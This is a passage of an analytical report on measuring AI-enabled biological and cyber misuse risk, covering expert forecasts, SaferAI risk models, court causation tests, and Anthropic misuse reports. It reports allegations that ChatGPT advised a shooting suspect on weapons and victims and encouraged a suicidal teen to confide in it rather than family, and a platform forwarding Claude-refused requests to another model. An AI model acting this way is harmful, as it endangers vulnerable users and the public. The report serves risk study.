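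Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that technology progresses quickly, which would make the risk of an epidemic 1.3 percent, and a 70 percent chance that it progresses slowly, which would make the risk 0.3 percent. AI passes a certain test 90 percent of the time if progress is fast and 10 percent of the time if it is slow, but the skill it tests has no effect on the risk. Anyone who learns that AI has passed should raise the probability of fast progress from 30 to 79 percent, which puts the risk at about 1.1 percent. If AI has failed, they should put the risk at about 0.35 percent. The forecast is about three times as high after a pass as after a failure, even though the skill causes none of the difference.

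The same problem affects the forecast with safeguards. Governments that require DNA screening may also fund better disease surveillance, which would lower the risk as well. Part of the drop from 1.25 to 0.4 percent could come from differences like this rather than from the safeguards.

Later events give some reason to doubt the 1.5 percent forecast. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If people had reacted as the forecast implied, their estimates of the risk would have risen about fivefold. But when Parry and colleagues at the same institute later surveyed 77 people, before the Active Site results came out, the median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 percent. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so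 the comparison is only rough.

The later survey did link the forecast to a trial result, which is closer to what a developer can measure. Parry and colleagues asked participants to estimate the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the web group. The median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so a fivefold difference in success rates only about doubled the estimated risk. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median was 1.3 percent.

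These forecasters expected less from a gain in skill than Righetti does, but their question also covered accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, which help for novices would hardly affect. If lone attackers account for half of the 0.3 percent and that half rises sevenfold, as in Righetti's estimate, the total would be 0.15 + 1.05 = 1.2 percent. That is still well above the forecasters' 0.7 percent, even though they considered a gain of 20 points and Righetti considered one of 10.

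The actual result of the trial changed their views only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning it, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In the first survey, a quarter of the participants had put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter had put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. The spread narrowed after they had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Because they were partly responding to other people's opinions, their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

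### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks leave more data than biological attacks do, so an analyst can estimate more of the chain from past events. Murray and colleagues built risk models for nine kinds of attack. The simplest resembles the invoice fraud example: an amateur with up to $1,000 to spend breaks into a small company's email and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. Others cover attacks on electricity networks, espionage by a leading state, and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

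Each risk model uses SaferAI's four-factor formula (actors, attempts, success and damage) and measures damage in dollars. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another.

The researchers then estimate every factor twice, without AI and with it. For the baseline, they use police and industry reports, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely, and a specialist checks each risk model. The reports have gaps because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet.

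#### From a benchmark score to a risk

For the estimate with AI, the researchers need to know how each factor changes as AI gets better at hacking. They measure this ability with two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. The researchers link each factor to whichever benchmark seems more relevant.

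They then ask experts to suppose that criminals had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and to estimate the probability of a particular step or the number of people who would attempt the attack. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Asking for this confidence separately is part of a published procedure that Murray and colleagues adopt to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their answers in a workshop and revise them.

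An AI rarely solves the tasks in order of difficulty, so the researchers need a rule for placing it on the BountyBench scale. They rank the tasks from easiest to hardest and add up the ranks of those the AI solved. They then place it where an AI that solved every task in order would have about the same total. For example, an AI that solved only tasks 3, 14 and 20 has a total of 37. The ranks of the first eight tasks add up to 36, so the researchers would place it at task 8. The ranking comes mostly from a language model's judgements of difficulty, and an expert checked some of them.

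The link is weakest for deception. Neither benchmark tests whether AI can write a convincing message, but the invoice fraud model shows the largest increase in risk from the AI of the time. That result therefore depends on judgements about how well AI can write personal emails and research its targets, and the benchmark scores are only a rough sign of general ability.

#### Human and simulated experts

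Each risk model needs many estimates. The ransomware model for small companies has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so an expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and an explanation. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine gave estimates only for the ransomware model. For the other eight risk models, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts.

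On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so if the simulated estimates for all three quantities were half as high as the human ones, the total would be an eighth as high. The human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were much higher than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

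This disagreement matters because the three quantities depend on criminals' behaviour, and the benchmarks provide little evidence about that. Knowing that AI can find a certain flaw helps a person estimate whether a break-in will work, but not how many more people will become criminals. The human experts also disagreed with each other far more about quantities than about probabilities. A few very high answers raised their average above the middle half of the simulated results.

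The human and simulated experts were both careless at times. For the case with AI, one human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without looking at the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a harder task than for an easier one, although they were told that the AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

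#### Why some risks appeared to fall

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of the time raised the expected annual damage above the baseline. It seemed to reduce the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools would slow down skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. That could be true, but the researchers also found an error in how the simulated experts described their uncertainty.

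For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers use a distribution whose mean depends on its lowest value, its most likely value and its highest value:

Mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate puts the most likely number of attackers at 20, with a range of 10 to 150. The mean is (10 + 4 × 20 + 150) ÷ 6 = 40. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the most likely number to 22, with a range of 12 to 40. The new mean is (12 + 4 × 22 + 40) ÷ 6, or about 23. The most likely number has risen by 10 percent, but the mean has fallen by more than 40 percent because the highest value dropped from 150 to 40.

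The simulated experts saw the wide, lopsided ranges in the baseline but often replaced them with narrow, symmetrical ones. An analyst could avoid this problem by asking for the ratio of the factor's value with AI to its value without AI, then multiplying the whole baseline range by that ratio. In the example, the best guess rises by a factor of 1.1, so the mean would rise from 40 to 44.

The same error probably affected the other seven risk models, where it would have made the increases look smaller than the simulated experts intended. Of these seven, the human experts completed only the ransomware model for small companies, so the other six have no human estimates for comparison.

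#### How old the scores are

The "current" AI in these results dates from October 2025, when the best model solved 55 percent of Cybench tasks and an AI agent had solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench tasks. Cybench scores had risen from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 20 percent for leading models in early 2025. AI has become much better at hacking since the simulations, as OpenAI's critical rating for its Astra model shows.

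The researchers can update the risk models without consulting the experts again, because the experts have already estimated each factor for harder tasks. They also calculated the risk from an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. This estimate was clearly higher than the one for the AI of October 2025, and it is probably a better guide to today's best models. But once an AI solves every task, its score and the estimated risk can't rise any further, even if AI continues to improve.

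The researchers also assume that criminals have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't respond with better protection. Both assumptions raise the estimates, so Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and suggest using the results to compare attacks and set priorities.

### Measured and judged inputs

The estimates differ in how much of the chain rests on data:

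| | Righetti | Forecasting Research Institute | Murray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs from data | Number of graduates, deaths in natural epidemics | None | Benchmark scores, part of the baseline |
| Inputs from judgement | Skill, intent, escalation, and AI's effect on them | The final probability | AI's effect on every factor |
| Reported figure | Median of simulations | Median expert | Mean of simulations |
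| Change with AI | About 7 times the baseline | About 5 times the baseline | Higher in 7 of 9 models |

All three rely on judgement for the step from what AI can do to what attackers achieve with it. The benchmark scores in SaferAI's models are exact, but the researchers have no data that link a score to a number of break-ins. Righetti starts from a trial result, which is closer to the harm than a benchmark score, but that result is hypothetical.

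The survey's final probability is the hardest to check, because a forecaster who answers 0.3 percent may have considered every step or none of them. If two people disagree about Righetti's estimate, they can find out whether they differ about skill or about intent. However, a direct forecast can include routes to an epidemic that Righetti's risk model leaves out.

#### Which inputs drive the uncertainty

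The widest ranges contribute most of the uncertainty in a product. For independent factors with lognormal distributions, each one's contribution is proportional to the square of the width of its range on a logarithmic scale, so a 100-fold range contributes four times as much as a tenfold one. These are Righetti's 90 percent ranges for people with doctorates, and the shares that follow from them:

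| Parameter | Range | Highest ÷ lowest | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 40,000–400,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Laboratory success | 5–50% | 10 | 10% |
| Operational success | 40–100% | 2.5 | 2% |
| Attempts per million per year | 0.03–3 | 100 | 38% |
| Escalation | 10–40% | 4 | 3% |
| Deaths | 100,000–10 million | 100 | 38% |

Intent and deaths account for about three quarters of the uncertainty. A perfect trial of laboratory skill would remove only about a tenth of the uncertainty in the estimate of total deaths. Righetti also names biologists' intent and the severity of epidemics as the main sources, and thinks intent will be the hardest to estimate, though government agencies with private information may be able to do better.

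A trial is more useful for estimating how much AI changes the risk. The number of deaths per epidemic appears in both the baseline and the estimate with AI, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. The chance of escalation also cancels, provided AI doesn't help attackers choose a more dangerous virus. Intent cancels only if AI doesn't change how many people try and the three groups differ in intent by the amounts Righetti assumes.

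Raising skill and intent together has a much larger effect than raising either alone. Righetti finds that raising only the graduates' laboratory success, to 10 percent, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and that raising only their attempts, to one per million people a year, leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year. An analyst who studies each factor separately would miss most of that increase.

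In SaferAI's models, the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, their success rate and the damage contribute about equally to the uncertainty. The factor that accounts for most of the added risk varies by kind of attack, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker. According to the simulated experts, this is because more attempts would raise the chance of arrest and attackers would lack the infrastructure for them.

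#### Who should supply the judgements

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop on these methods where participants considered three sources of estimates. Specialists give the most valid answers but are scarce. Skilled forecasters might partly replace them, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much an AI's ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. AI models that simulate experts are cheap and fast, but some participants worried that there is little evidence that they are accurate.

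SaferAI's comparison between human and simulated experts doesn't settle the question, because it measures agreement rather than accuracy. The human estimates of the number of attackers could be ten times too high, or the simulated ones ten times too low. According to the workshop paper, human experts disagree so much with one another that their answers are an uncertain standard for judging the AI's. A count of real outcomes, such as frauds reported in a year, would be a better standard if analysts could work out how many of those frauds involved AI.

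## What recorded incidents can show

A count of frauds that involved AI would not show how many of them AI caused, because case files rarely record what the criminal would have done without it. In each of the following three cases, the person used ChatGPT before the harm occurred.

### Three cases from 2025

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier in the US Army's special forces, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas after shooting himself. Fortune (2025) reported that police found he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and the legality of fireworks in Arizona. A news report archived in the AI Incident Database describes police slides showing further questions, including where to buy guns and explosive material along his route. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT responded with information already public on the internet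 and warned against illegal activities.

Given his training, Livelsberger could probably have found and understood the same information elsewhere, so the chatbot may only have saved him time. The attack caused seven minor injuries and almost no damage to the hotel, according to an earlier report in Fortune (2025), which also quoted the sheriff's view that Livelsberger had probably planned something worse. An estimate based on the damage he intended would have been far too high, even though he carried out the attack. Because he died, no criminal trial will examine the chatbot's part in the attack.

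In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused on which weapon to use and on where and when he would find the most potential victims. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged harm. Elizabeth Brown of *Reason* magazine, quoted in The College Fix, argued that the accused had asked hundreds of questions that did not in themselves point to a mass shooting. A safeguard that rates each question separately would have trouble recognizing the risk in such a conversation.

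The widow of one victim of the Florida State University shooting sued OpenAI in May 2026, a month after Florida's attorney general announced a criminal investigation. In September, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has since argued that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

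Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him, encouraged him to confide in it rather than in his family, and continued the conversations even though OpenAI's systems had tracked his decline. According to Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times, the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages.

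OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Claims Journal (2025) reports its two main arguments, that Raine had told the chatbot about having suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These figures don't measure how the conversations affected him. The public availability of the information matters less here than in the other two cases, because the parents mainly object to the relationship that the chatbot encouraged. A web page would not have discouraged him from talking to his family. A fair baseline would have to include the people he might have turned to instead and any good done by the messages directing him to seek help.

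On January 30, 2026, a judge heard a petition to handle this case together with similar suits from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles, according to an order of the Superior Court of California (2026). In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen such suits, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last years. In August the judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare to the states' earlier claims against Meta. On December 1, the families in San Francisco were still waiting to learn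 whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### What courts mean by a cause

The usual legal test for causation is the "but for" test, under which conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If Livelsberger would have found the same information by searching the web and then carried out the same attack, ChatGPT's answers were not a but-for cause of the explosion.

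As the asbestos case showed, everyone can escape liability under the test when there were more causes than were needed to produce the harm. Many US courts avoid this by asking whether each defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instructions use this wording and include an optional sentence saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges leave that sentence out when two independent causes were each enough to cause the harm.

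The worker exposed to asbestos at all five mines resembles a user who gets the same plan from several chatbots. The comparison does not fit a user who asks one chatbot and never searches the web, because that user has only one source. A company can still argue that the harm would have happened without its product, but that argument depends on whether the user would have searched, not just on whether the information was available.

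The user's own decision to act is a further complication. A deliberate crime by someone else can be a "superseding cause", which breaks the legal link between an earlier careless act and the harm. A foreseeable crime usually doesn't break the link. For example, a landlord who ignores broken locks may be liable when an intruder attacks a tenant. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act, except when a hospital or jail had the person in its care, or when the defendant's conduct brought about the person's state of mind.

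This is why the parties argue so much about what OpenAI knew. The 377 flagged messages are weak evidence of what Raine would have done without the chatbot, but they are directly relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI also blames Raine's "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress. California juries can divide responsibility by percentage, so this argument could reduce what OpenAI has to pay even if it does not defeat the claim.

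The law professor John Banzhaf expects the free speech defence to fail in the Florida case. According to The College Fix, he compares the case with one in which a publisher tried the same defence without success after a murderer had used one of its books for advice. However, that publisher had conceded for the purposes of its defence that it intended to help criminals, whereas OpenAI denies intending this.

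### The probability that assistance caused a success

When nobody can establish what a particular attacker would have done, an analyst can estimate how likely it is that the assistance made the difference. The formula uses the risk ratio:

Probability of causation = 1 − (1 ÷ risk ratio)

Suppose 7 in 100 people succeed with AI and 5 in 100 similar people succeed without it, a ratio of 1.4. Five of the seven successes would have happened anyway and the AI caused the other two, so the probability that the AI caused any one of the seven is 2/7, or 29 percent.

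The Active Site trial's estimated ratio for a typical laboratory task is also 1.4. The upper end of the trial's range, 2.62, gives 62 percent. The lower end, 0.74, gives a negative number, which would mean that AI prevented more successes than it caused. The ratio of 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based biology tasks gives 76 percent.

The formula works only if the ratio fits the person and the task. Both trials tested novices on biology, so neither ratio applies to a trained soldier with a vehicle full of fireworks. An analyst would need a trial with people of similar training, and nobody could safely run one on the real task.

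The ratio must also count people who would not have tried without AI. In the invoice fraud example, the ratio among those who sent an email is 1.25, which gives a probability of 20 percent. The ratio among all 500 would-be fraudsters is 2.5, which gives 60 percent, the correct figure because the model caused three of the five payments.

The 29 percent figure also assumes that AI never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. If bad advice caused all five people who would have succeeded alone to fail, while good advice helped seven others succeed, the success rates would still be 7 and 5 percent and the ratio 1.4, but the AI would have caused all seven successes. Without this assumption, 29 percent is only a minimum. In transcripts from the Active Site trial, models gave some participants wrong advice, which suggests that the assumption is not entirely safe.

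The result also depends on the deadline. If ten times as many people succeed within a month with AI as without it, the formula gives 90 percent. But all of them might have succeeded within six months without AI, in which case the AI only brought the harm forward.

#### Verdicts and averages

Plaintiffs in a civil case have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50 percent. By the formula, this requires a ratio above 2. A US federal appeals court applied that rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), requiring families to show that a drug had more than doubled the likelihood of birth defects.

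The more-likely-than-not rule can give misleading totals. Suppose 100 attackers succeed using an AI that multiplies the success rate by 1.4, and no other evidence distinguishes their cases. The AI probably caused about 29 of the successes, but a court that considered each case separately would attribute none to it. If the AI multiplied the success rate by 2.5, the court would attribute all 100 to it, although it caused about 60. An analyst estimating the added harm should therefore add up the probabilities that the AI caused each success instead of counting verdicts.

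### Rising numbers of attacks

The number of offenders with chatbot records is weak evidence by itself that AI contributes to crime. If 40 percent of adults use chatbots, about 40 percent of offenders will have used one even if AI has no effect on crime. Changes over time seem more informative, and in autumn 2026 the numbers for cyberattacks rose sharply.

In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*.

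The Japanese figures amount to about 52 reports a day, at least 7.8 times the spring rate of fewer than seven. An analyst who used 7.8 as the risk ratio in the formula would attribute 87 percent of October's breaches to AI, which would be right only if nothing else had changed.

Several other changes could raise the number of reports. Criminals may have found a serious flaw in widely used software. One break-in at a supplier can lead to reports from many of its customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attack on one software provider that exposed the data of about 200 client organisations. Companies may also have become better at noticing breaches, or quicker to report them.

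The British statement has a different gap, because it concerns only attackers who use AI. Suppose a country has 200 attacks a month, and the number involving AI rises from 20 to 160 because existing criminals start using it. Attacks with AI are eight times as common, but the total is the same. To combine the strengths of both sources, an analyst would have to count all attacks in one country and record which of them involved AI.

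Recorded incidents alone do not show how many attacks would have happened without AI. Estimating that number requires a comparison group, such as a type of crime that AI hardly helps with. In an invented example, break-ins through known software flaws rise from 100 to 400 a month after criminals get a new AI tool, while frauds with stolen bank cards rise from 100 to 150. If both would otherwise have grown by the same proportion, there would have been 150 break-ins without the tool. The tool therefore caused about 250 of the 400 break-ins, and there were about 2.7 times as many (400 ÷ 150) as there would have been without it.

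If card thieves become hackers, hacking rises and card theft falls, so this comparison would overstate the effect on crime as a whole. It could also understate how much AI helps attackers. If companies strengthen their networks in response to AI, the number of break-ins could stay flat even though each attacker has become far more effective. Incident counts also leave out the damage from each incident, so the analyst would need data on losses as well.

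### What company misuse reports record

AI companies see the attacker's conversations with the model, which police statistics lack. In its September 2026 report, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

An AI company can sometimes see the harm from a cyberattack directly, because the attacker's AI agents work inside the victim's network. Anthropic describes a group with links to Russian espionage that took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency, and criminals who took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. It is less certain what the attackers could have done without AI. Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

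For other kinds of misuse, records often cover only the earlier steps in the causal chain. An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic reports the number of messages but not how much money the users lost.

A company may also learn of failures more easily than of successes. Anthropic reports that a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired the rocket. Anthropic concludes that the test failed, because the group came back within hours to ask what had gone wrong. If the rocket had worked, the group would have had less reason to return.

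#### Five biology cases

The same report contains five cases of biological research that could support weapons development:

| Research | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Safeguards blocked the requests, and Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Weeks of help with planning and analysis, from weaker models only |
| Grant application on viruses related to smallpox | A complete draft in about an hour |
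| Catalogue and redesign of venom toxins | Help with a project that aimed to develop medicines |
| Redesign of several other toxins | Help with research and deliberately vague progress reports |

None of these records shows that anyone suffered harm. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended any, and says that the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, says that the cases cannot establish any link to a weapons programme, since all the germs involved already threaten public health somewhere. To judge whether there was a link, he would look at the scientists' publications, their funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. The scientists had hidden their locations from Anthropic, but they might have done so to conceal a secret programme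 or just to get the best tools from a country where access was blocked.

The cases are more useful as evidence about safeguards. In the chikungunya case, the operator of the researchers' platform was back within days of the ban. The platform also sent another company's model questions that Claude would refuse, and Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. A count of Claude's refusals would include these requests as successes, although the researchers may have got what they wanted from the other model.

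The five cases do not show how common such research is either, because Anthropic selected its most notable examples. Its 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions is closer to a proper sample. In that search, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search covered only conversations that Anthropic could see and link to such institutions, so it would miss anyone who ran a downloadable model on their own computer.

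Counts of banned accounts are an even poorer guide. Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost eight times as many. But the count includes accounts that broke the rules on where people may use the service, and it rises whenever detection improves.

Companies could estimate how many groups of attackers they miss by comparing lists of the groups they detect. Suppose one company detects 30 groups, another detects 20, and six are on both lists. The first company has found six of the second's 20 groups, or 30 percent. If it finds the same share of all groups, there are about 100 in total, and the two companies together have found 44. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The method assumes that detection by one company doesn't make detection by the other more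 likely. This assumption fails when platforms send questions refused by one model to another, or when companies warn each other about attackers. The lists then overlap more, so the estimated total is too low.

### What the absence of attacks shows

No known attacker has used AI to start an epidemic in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. This is reassuring, but it hardly helps to choose between Righetti's estimates of about 0.15 percent a year without advanced AI and about 1 percent with it. The chance of four quiet years is the yearly chance of no attack multiplied by itself four times:

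| Yearly probability of an attack | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6% |

Someone who considered the first two estimates equally likely in 2022 should now put the probability of the lower one at 50.9 percent. It would take about 270 quiet years to make the lower estimate ten times as likely as the higher one. Even the 50.9 percent is too high, because Righetti's higher estimate applies only once AI has passed two demanding tests. If AI had passed them a year ago, only one of the past four years would count, and the probability would be 50.2 percent.

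Four years without an attack are evidence against the prediction that attacks would occur in most years. Safeguards were in place during that time, so those years are weaker evidence of what would happen without the safeguards.

An absence of recorded incidents is more informative when the events should be common. If an analyst predicted five successful invoice frauds a year with a certain tool, and good records showed none in four years, the prediction would almost certainly be wrong. For epidemics, the nearest equivalent is counting attempts, which are far more frequent than successes. Righetti's figures for each group imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year without advanced AI and 5.2 with it, or about 11 and 21 over four years.

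The public would probably hear of few of these attempts. If one attempt in 30 became known, as the figures for ricin suggest, the chance of hearing of none in four years would be about 70 percent at the lower rate and 50 percent at the higher one. Hearing of none is weak evidence, but it separates the two estimates better than the absence of epidemics does.

An intelligence agency that saw every attempt would learn much more. If it counted ten in four years, the lower rate would be about 35 times as likely as the higher one, assuming Righetti's underlying rates were correct. But the top of Righetti's range for how often people with doctorates make attempts is 100 times the bottom. The agency would do better to compare its count with its own records from before 2022, as long as it had looked equally hard in both periods.
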